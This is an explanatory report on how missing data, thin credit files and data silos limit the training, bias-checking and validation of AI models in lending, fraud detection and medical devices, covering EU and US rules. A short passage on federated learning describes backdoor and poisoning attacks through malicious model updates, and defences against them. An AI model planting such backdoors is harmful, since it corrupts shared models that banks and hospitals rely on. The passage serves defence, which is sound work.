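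The missing part can be most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub made 53,367 of the loans, and 8,644 of those borrowers (16%) defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. The default rate among all applicants would have been 2% if all of them had repaid and 89% if none had. The true rate is surely well inside that range, but the repayment records alone cannot show where.

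The gap also hides unfairness. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the lender accepts 900 of them from group A but only 500 from group B. If 5% of the borrowers it accepts from each group default, its records show the same repayment rate for both groups. They don't show that the lender refused 500 people in group B who would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a measure based on accepted applicants misses any disparity among those refused. The lender can still compare acceptance rates, but it cannot tell how much of any difference between them reflects real risk.

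Lenders often try to fill the gap by guessing how refused applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. It concludes that the data do not contain enough information to make the correction, because the bank's records would look the same whether 6% or 30% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeated retraining on such guesses can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it is for rare crimes, because only 4% of the bank's borrowers defaulted.

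*AI-BAAM* (2025) shows how easily a lender could trust its own model too much. The study trained a model on small Malaysian firms that had received loans, then used it to score 264 that had not. The model rated 256 of them high-risk and none low-risk, and the study concluded that the refusals reflected genuine risk. That may be right, but without loans, these firms had no repayment records to check the scores against.

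A more reliable method is to lend to a small random sample of refused applicants. One per cent of LendingClub's refusals would be about 3,370 loans. If 30% of those borrowers defaulted, the lender would know the default rate for all refused applicants to within about 1.6 percentage points. But it would also make around 1,000 bad loans, which harm the borrowers as well as the lender.

Hospitals face a similar problem because doctors order a confirming test for only some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long known this as verification bias. Suppose 10% of each of two groups have a disease, but doctors test 80% of the cases in one group and 50% in the other. The records would show rates of 8% and 5%, and a model would learn that the second group is at lower risk. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of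 AI Systems* describes several US studies that found this kind of gap, with patients from racial and ethnic minorities less likely to get a diagnostic scan.

### Thin files and false alarms

Some people are hard to score because lenders know little about them. A single missed payment gives someone with four payments on record a missed-payment rate of 25%, compared with less than 2% for someone with sixty. Young adults and recent immigrants often have short records, or "thin files", and an immigrant's good record may be held by a lender in another country. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in approval rates. More information about these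 borrowers would therefore help more than a better model of the same files.

It is also difficult to test whether a new method is fair to these people. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) set out to study the problem for African digital lenders, but it predicted who has a bank account instead of who repays, because the available loan data had too little information on protected groups. Owning an account depends partly on whether a branch is nearby, so it is a weak substitute for repayment.

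Fraud and money-laundering models also fail customers by flagging honest people. In Project Hertha's simulation, banks working alone would wrongly flag 560 of 99,000 honest customers. If 5% of those customers regularly sent money to relatives abroad, and the model wrongly flagged 4% of them, they would account for 198 of the false alarms. The other 362 would fall on the remaining 94,050 customers, a rate of 0.4%. Customers who sent money abroad would then be about ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged, yet the model's overall precision would be the same as if the false alarms were spread evenly. Banks rarely publish false-alarm rates by group, so outsiders cannot tell how uneven the real rates are. Isolation makes some of these mistakes more likely, as with the house sale that a bank cannot see, but shared warnings can also spread one bank's error to others.

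A bank that closes an account also has a selective-labels problem. If the customer was honest, the bank never sees the months of ordinary payments that would have shown this, and if it records the account as criminal, it will train its next model on a wrong label. Complaints and appeals are among the few ways to correct the label, but secrecy rules can prevent a bank from telling the customer what it suspected.

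### What Article 10 of the AI Act demands

Checking whether a model fails an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it. The GDPR treats ethnicity, like health, as sensitive data, and many European banks and hospitals do not record ethnicity at all. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this sense, so it is easier to check how a model performs across them. US law generally forbids lenders to ask about race, except on mortgage applications, where it requires them to ask. For other loans, analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors.

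The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to look for bias. These systems include most AI in medical devices, as well as models that score people's creditworthiness or set their life and health insurance premiums. The Act excludes fraud detection from the credit-scoring category, so the duty generally doesn't apply to the models that wrongly flag bank customers.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to check their training and test data for gaps and for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and to take measures to prevent those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used and reflect the geographical setting where that matters. The developer of a model trained in Munich and sold in rural Portugal would need some evidence that the data suit the patients there. Developers may combine datasets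 to meet the standard, which gives them a reason to seek partners, but Article 10 does not oblige any partner to share data.

The Act does not define "sufficiently representative" numerically. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that a draft technical standard on testing for bias opened for public comment in October 2026. Until European standards bodies finish it, companies can largely choose their own measure of fairness.

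### The exception for detecting bias

The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems, as an exception, to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Under this exception, a hospital can now use sensitive data to check a product it has bought for bias, and a bank can do the same for its fraud model, but the extension does not require these checks.

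To use sensitive data to correct bias, an organisation must still show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be good enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends. The EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January 2026 to limit the exception to what is strictly necessary, according to National Law Review, and the final text does so.

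The exception in the EU AI Act's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* does not allow any other party to receive or access the sensitive data. Five hospitals therefore cannot use it to pool data on their patients' ethnicity, and would need another legal ground, such as research. Each could still test the model on its own patients and share only totals, such as the model having found six out of ten cases. Adding those totals would give a usable estimate of the model's performance for a small group, although very small counts can identify people.

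The 2026 amendments also postponed the duties in Article 10, which will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exception already applies, so organisations can look for bias before they are required to.

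### Does pooling cure the problem?

Pooling can help a small group as it helps with a rare disease, by supplying more examples. *CheXclusion* (2021) provides some evidence for this. It trained models on three public chest X-ray collections, separately and combined, and compared recall between groups of patients. Every model had gaps, but the one trained on the combined data had the smallest. The collections came from different institutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more varied data and how much from more data.

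But if all the hospitals in a pool have the same mix of patients, group B is still only 5% of the total. Training normally minimises the average error:

total error = 0.95 × (error in A) + 0.05 × (error in B)

Suppose group A makes up 95% of the pooled records and group B 5%, and a change to the model would lower the error in group A by 1 percentage point but raise it in group B by 10. The overall error would fall by 0.45 points (0.95 − 0.50), so training would favour the change, whatever the size of the pool. A more flexible model may avoid this trade-off by treating the groups differently, but only if it has enough examples of group B and can distinguish them from group A.

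A model trained on pooled records can still do worst for the smallest group. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes four models trained to predict which patients would return to hospital after bowel cancer surgery, using 112,077 patients from a US registry that pools many hospitals' records. The researchers tested whether the models gave each group favourable predictions at similar rates. The models passed for Black and White patients and failed only for patients recorded as "Other", who made up less than 6% of the total. That category mixes different groups and may include people whose race was recorded wrongly, so more records would not necessarily have helped.

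Pooling changes a group's share only if the partners' patients differ. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* compares two programmes for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those with low incomes. Black members made up 12.4% of the Washington programme and 43.9% of the Virginia one. A pool drawn equally from both would be 28% Black, but if Washington supplied nine-tenths of the records, the share would be under 16%. Federated averaging has the same effect, so a small clinic that serves mostly group B may have little influence on the shared model.

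The partners can instead give each group equal weight in training. In the example above, the total error would then rise by 4.5 points, so training would not make the change, and group A would not get its 1-point improvement. Equal weighting relies heavily on a few records if group B is small, and it requires knowing who belongs to the group. Rebalancing also does not always work. In *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*, the model did slightly worse for Hispanic patients than for White ones, and reducing the number of White patients did not fully remove the gap. The original gap was small enough to be due to chance, but a similar gap in a larger dataset was not due to chance.

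Pooling can recover some of lenders' missing repayment outcomes, because one lender may have accepted an applicant whom another refused. If five lenders each refused half of all applicants independently, all five would refuse only about 3% (0.5⁵). In practice, many lenders use similar credit scores and refuse many of the same people. Pooling their records would add no repayment history for those people, however many such lenders joined.

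## How can a model be checked when its data cannot be seen?

A hospital that will not send its scans to a developer for training usually will not send them for testing either, so data silos leave developers short of data for both.

| Who needs to check | What they want to know | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model work at sites that did not help to train it? | Those sites' records |
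| Buyer | Does it work for our own patients or customers? | The training data, and often enough cases of its own |
| Regulator, before release | Is it safe across the whole country? | Most evidence beyond what the developer submits |
| Regulator, after release | Is it getting worse? | Outcomes from the sites that use it |

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model's true recall is 80%. In 95% of tests on *n* true cases, the measured recall will fall within this distance of the truth:

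1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

| True cases in the test | 95% interval | Patients needed if 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 5,000 |
| 246 | ±5 points | 24,600 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 100,000 |

A hospital that measures a recall of 80% on 50 cases cannot rule out that the model misses three cases in ten.

Testing more cases from one hospital makes the estimate of recall more precise only for that hospital, because recall varies between hospitals. If its standard deviation between hospitals is 8 points, a test on 1,000 cases at one hospital would estimate the average across all hospitals only to within about 16 points. Splitting the 1,000 cases evenly among twenty hospitals would estimate the average to within about 4 points.

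Published tests are often much smaller. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that reached the US market by 2023. Sample sizes were reported for only 46.7% of them, with a median of 300 patients or samples. Test locations were reported for 18.4%, with a median of four sites. If one in ten of 300 patients had the disease, the test would contain 30 cases and the interval would be ±14 points.

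### What the FDA requires

Over 90% of AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a developer to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require a prospective test, which follows new patients instead of using old records. The older product may never have had such a test either, so one product after another can reach the market without this evidence.

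Developers now report testing at several sites more often. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 1,227 public summaries of FDA decisions. The share that mentioned a test at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share with a prospective test stayed at around 10%. The language model's answers on whether a test had several sites matched those of human reviewers about 90% of the time. Part of the rise may come from fuller summaries. Testing at several sites also does not guarantee external validation, because some of those sites may have supplied training data.

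Few tests measure whether patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of the trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness, and most of the others measured accuracy. The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's pages, so they probably missed some. The FDA may also hold evidence that it does not publish, but a hospital choosing between products cannot use it.

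A hospital that retrains a product on its own patients has a slightly different model from the one the FDA reviewed. To allow for this, developers can agree a change plan with the agency in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan does not need a new application as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives non-binding recommendations on what the plan should contain.

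Other rules are unfinished. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including after release. It has put the final version on its "B-list", the lower of its two priority lists. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to test and monitor devices that use generative AI.

US law does not require FDA clearance for certain software tools that advise doctors, if the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, described earlier, without clearance.

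### What European law adds

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess products. The manufacturer must support its claims with clinical evidence and keep collecting data after release. It must report serious incidents and any statistically significant rise in less serious ones.

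Hospitals can avoid most of these requirements for software they build and use themselves, but not if they transfer it to another legal entity. The five hospitals in the earlier example could therefore lose the exemption by sharing their model.

From August 2028, the AI Act will add the data standards in Article 10 and duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. It entitles notified bodies and national authorities to see training and test data where they need to, remotely if necessary. A company that trained its model by federated learning never had the records, so it would have to arrange access at every hospital that took part. Contracts between the partners need to provide for this before training starts.

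### How a bank checks a model trained on other banks' data

Bank supervisors use "model risk" to mean the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the OCC and the FDIC, replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Validation has three parts: examining the model's design, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring it in use.

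The guidance accepts that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods. A bank should still understand how the supplier designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes these expectations as more streamlined than the old ones. They are not enforceable, and a bank that departs from them will not face criticism for that alone. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects more. Under its 2023 principles, banks should satisfy themselves that a supplier's model has been validated as strictly as their own models, and check that the supplier's data are relevant to their customers.

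A bank considering a fraud model trained on payments from several other banks can test it on its own past payments. With the number of alerts held equal, the bank can compare how many confirmed frauds the model and its existing system find. If the bank already sends data to the supplier, it must use payments made after training ended, because the model may have learned from the earlier ones.

This test covers only frauds that the bank knows about. To look for others, investigators can check a random sample of accounts that the model did not flag. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 100,000 accounts, and 400 of the flagged accounts are criminal. Investigators then check 1,000 of the other 99,000 and find four more criminal accounts. That suggests the model missed about 396 and has a recall of about 50%. Because four is such a small number, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 28% to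 79%. The bank would have to investigate many more unflagged accounts to get a useful estimate, and most of their owners would be innocent.

The April guidance excludes generative AI and agents (AI systems that act on their own). KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about both. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a new set of questions for examiners to ask about AI.

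### Sending the model to the data

Developers can send a model to each hospital for testing instead of collecting the hospitals' records. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) describe an open platform for this in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*.

A committee first defines the task, the data format and the measure of success. Developers package their models so that they run the same way on any computer. Each hospital converts its records to the agreed format, downloads the models and runs them on its own machines, so the records never leave the hospital. It then reviews the scores and decides whether to release them.

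Researchers used the platform in a competition to test models that outline brain tumours, using hidden scans at 32 institutions on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) found that the models worked well on average but failed on some kinds of data (*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms with the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge*). A test at two or three leading hospitals could easily have missed those failures.

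Results from separate hospitals are easy to combine, but the overall figure can hide poor results at one site or for a small group of patients. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, therefore recommends reporting results for each site as well as the average.

The tester still cannot tell why the model failed at a site. The hospital may have an unusual scanner, or its doctors may have labelled the scans wrongly. Someone with access to the scans has to check them, so this kind of testing depends on willing staff at each site. Developers also have to trust hospitals with a copy of the model, although protected hardware can reduce the risk of sharing it.

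### Testing before staff rely on it

Hospitals can run a new model silently, with its predictions hidden from doctors, and compare the predictions with what happens to patients. Silent testing measures performance on the patients the hospital will use the model for. It also exposes practical faults, such as a blood test result that arrives too late for the model to use.

Many hospitals do not test predictive models on their own data. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. The hospitals reported their own practices, and the survey does not show how large or careful the checks were.

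Small hospitals may not be able to do much better alone. A hospital with 100 cases a year would take about two and a half years to collect the 246 cases needed for an interval of ±5 points, and by then the supplier may have released a new version of the model.

### Independent testing laboratories

A laboratory with its own collection of records can test many products on the same cases. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms for detecting eye damage from diabetes, made by five companies, on 311,604 images of US veterans' eyes. Recall ranged from 51% to 86%, a difference that buyers could not have learned from each company's own tests. The companies took part voluntarily, so products that perform poorly may be missing.

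*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a network of laboratories to test health AI products in the United States. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, began to organise such a network. Critics objected that large companies could influence the tests of smaller competitors' products. A laboratory at a leading university hospital may also test mostly on that hospital's patients, and a good result there would not show that a product works at a rural clinic.

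Europe is building shared data collections that could also be used to check models. The European Science-Media Hub's *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy* (2026) describes EUCAIM, an EU-funded network with more than 60 million cancer images from over 150,000 patients. The network's scientific director says companies can use it to validate products as they seek regulatory approval. The article does not report how many have done so.

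A hidden test set loses its value if developers can submit models repeatedly. Suppose a company submits twenty versions of a model, each with a true recall of 80%, and the laboratory tests each one on a separate sample of 50 hidden cases. By luck alone, the best version would typically score about 90%. Laboratories need to limit the number of attempts, report all of them, or regularly replace the cases.

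### What incident reports reveal

US manufacturers must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to, and any malfunction that could contribute to one. Hospitals must also report such deaths and serious injuries. Anyone can search the database of these reports, so in principle one hospital can learn from another's accident.

Li and colleagues found 1,852 reports about AI devices up to mid-2025, many of them with the wrong codes. When a language model and the manufacturer chose different codes for the type of event, and human reviewers preferred one of the two, the reviewers chose the language model's 88% of the time. One manufacturer had coded a report as an injury although the patient, who had come for a scan after a suspected stroke, had died.

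Incident reports reveal sudden failures better than wrong predictions. A doctor who overlooks a tumour that the software also missed may never learn of the error, or may blame it on the patient's unusual anatomy. The reports also don't show how often hospitals used each device, so a device with ten reports isn't necessarily less safe than one with two.

ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, runs a separate reporting network. In August, ECRI (2026) extended the network to record and investigate errors involving AI, and called for more data. The change is too recent to show whether hospitals will report more.

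### Harm too thin for any one hospital to notice

Suppose 200 hospitals use a model that misses an average of two cancers a year at each hospital, and a faulty update raises the average to three. Even without the update, a hospital would see three or more misses in about one year in three by chance, so a hospital that saw three would have little reason to suspect the update.

Together, the hospitals would expect 400 missed cancers a year, and chance would typically move that total by about 20. A total of 600 would be far more than chance would explain. Even 20 hospitals would have good evidence if they missed 60 cancers when they expected to miss 40. Each hospital would need to share only how many cancers were missed and how many patients were scanned, as long as they all counted misses the same way.

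The FDA already monitors medicines this way. Its Sentinel system sends queries to insurers and health systems, which run them on their own records and return summaries. AI devices have had no equivalent, but on 3 December ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how they perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data and that recruitment runs until March 2027. The results should eventually appear in public dashboards.

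A hospital also needs to be able to act on a warning. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, as reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

Monitoring has to account for the model's own effects on outcomes. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Banks have the same problem when they block a payment and never learn whether it was fraudulent. Hospitals and banks can compare sites that switch the model on at different times, which makes its effect easier to separate from other changes.

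### Why joint training is hard to audit

Someone auditing a model trained at one hospital can ask to see the records. In federated learning, the coordinator cannot inspect the partners' records, and if the partners use secure aggregation, it cannot see their individual contributions either. A hospital could mislabel its scans, include the same patients twice or run an old version of the software without anyone else noticing.

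Kuo and colleagues report that practitioners described unclear evaluation standards as one obstacle, and they suggest better auditing tools and more comprehensive tests. Several partial checks are already possible. An auditor can visit each site and compare a sample of records with their labels. Protected hardware can confirm which program a hospital ran, but not whether its data were correct. Each partner can also test every new version of the shared model on its own records and report any sudden fall in accuracy.

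The other partners can find out what one partner contributed by training a second model without that partner's data and comparing the two models. Checking ten partners this way takes ten extra training runs, and a small partner's influence may still be too slight for a test to detect.

### When a partner sends a bad update

A bad update can come from a software fault, wrong labels or a deliberate attack. Plain averaging does not protect against any of these. If nine banks each send a value of 1 for some parameter and the tenth sends −50, the average is −4.1, so one participant has changed its sign. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no method based on a fixed weighted sum can withstand even one participant who may send anything.

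The partners can limit the size of each update. If every value must lie between -2 and 2, the average becomes 0.7. They can also use the median, which stays at 1. Both methods can suppress honest contributions. A clinic with unusual patients may send an unusual update, and a rule that ignores outliers would discard what the model could have learned from it.

Some attacks are harder to spot because they affect only particular inputs and leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this. Ordinary tests may not include the affected inputs, so partners need to check who can change the data and software at each site, as well as the model's test scores.

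Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Back to the Drawing Board* that federated learning with simple defences was highly robust to attack under realistic conditions. This is reassuring mainly for systems with many participants, where an attacker controls a tiny share of them. In a federation of ten banks, one compromised bank is a tenth of the participants. But banks know one another and sign contracts, so a deliberate attack by a partner is less likely than a mistake or a break-in.

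Secure aggregation makes these defences harder to apply, because the coordinator cannot take the median of values it cannot see. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for participants to prove that a hidden update is within an agreed size limit. This limits the damage a malicious update can do, but a malicious update within the size limit would still pass the check.

### Taking data back out

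If a hospital leaves a federation or a patient withdraws consent, it is simple to leave their records out of future training, but the existing model has already learned from them.

The coordinator cannot just subtract the hospital's past updates, because every later update from the other partners built on them. If the hospital joined in round 20 of 100, the coordinator can remove its influence fully by returning to the model saved after round 19 and repeating the other 81 rounds without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that requires less retraining. Developers divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the predictions. With ten equal parts, removing one patient's data means retraining only one of the ten models. However, each model trains on less data, so some of the benefit of pooling is lost.

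It is also hard to prove that a developer has removed data from a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training on different data can produce the same parameters. An auditor therefore has to check the removal process, not only the finished model.

The GDPR does not always require retraining. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, and researchers can refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously impair the research. If the model is truly anonymous, it contains no personal data to erase. US regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

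A hospital that wants the right to leave should therefore settle the terms before it joins. The contract can specify whether the other members may keep using the current model, who pays for retraining and how long the coordinator must keep earlier versions.

### Who pays when the model is wrong

New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. An injured patient can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, a court can presume that the product was defective. A developer that used federated learning may not hold the training records, so this rule may help the patient less. The court can still presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

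The rules do not make clear whether a hospital that only sends model updates counts as the maker of a component. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which would help five hospitals that give their model away.

In the United States, patients can sue the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer. The Supreme Court has largely blocked state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process, but not over most devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Most AI manufacturers can therefore be sued, although the patient must show that the software, and not the doctor's judgement, caused the harm.

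A customer whose bank closes their account because of a false alarm has a weaker position. The EU rules cover injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so the customer would have to rely on contract or data protection law. US supervisors hold banks responsible for activities that banks outsource, but banks owe that responsibility to the supervisor, and it does not give the customer compensation.

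The technology that hides each partner's contribution to a joint model also hides whose mistake caused any harm. A small clinic may not be able to afford an equal share of the losses, but partners can agree in advance to divide them according to each partner's size or expected benefit, or they can take out insurance together.

### One model, ten banks

A well-checked shared model can still create a danger that no single bank's tests will reveal. Suppose ten banks each have their own fraud model, with a 20% chance of missing a new kind of scam. If the models fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If the banks share one model, the chance is 20%. On average, two banks miss the scam in either case, but when the shared model misses it, all ten banks do. A criminal who finds a way past the shared model can use the same method at every bank.

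Different banks' models are not fully independent, because banks buy similar software and train their models on similar customers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person?* that models trained on shared data were more likely to fail the same people. If lenders share training data, a borrower wrongly refused by one is therefore more likely to be refused by others.

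In lending, a shared mistake can also be self-fulfilling. If lenders share a credit model that wrongly rates an industry as risky, they may all cut lending to it at once. Sound firms then cannot renew their loans and some default, which appears to confirm the prediction. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) about reliance on a few suppliers and about models that lead firms to act alike. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that bank regulators are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

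Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, each bank should consider whether several of its own models depend on the same data or methods. A supervisor would have to check for this across banks, and would need a list of which banks use which models. The EU has begun to collect this kind of information. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and has let European authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly.

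Banks can reduce the danger without giving up what they learn from one another. They can install updates at different times, so that a fault appears at one bank before it reaches the rest, and keep an older system ready as a backup. They can also use the design that worked best in Project Hertha's simulation, where each bank kept its own model and used the shared risk scores as one more input.
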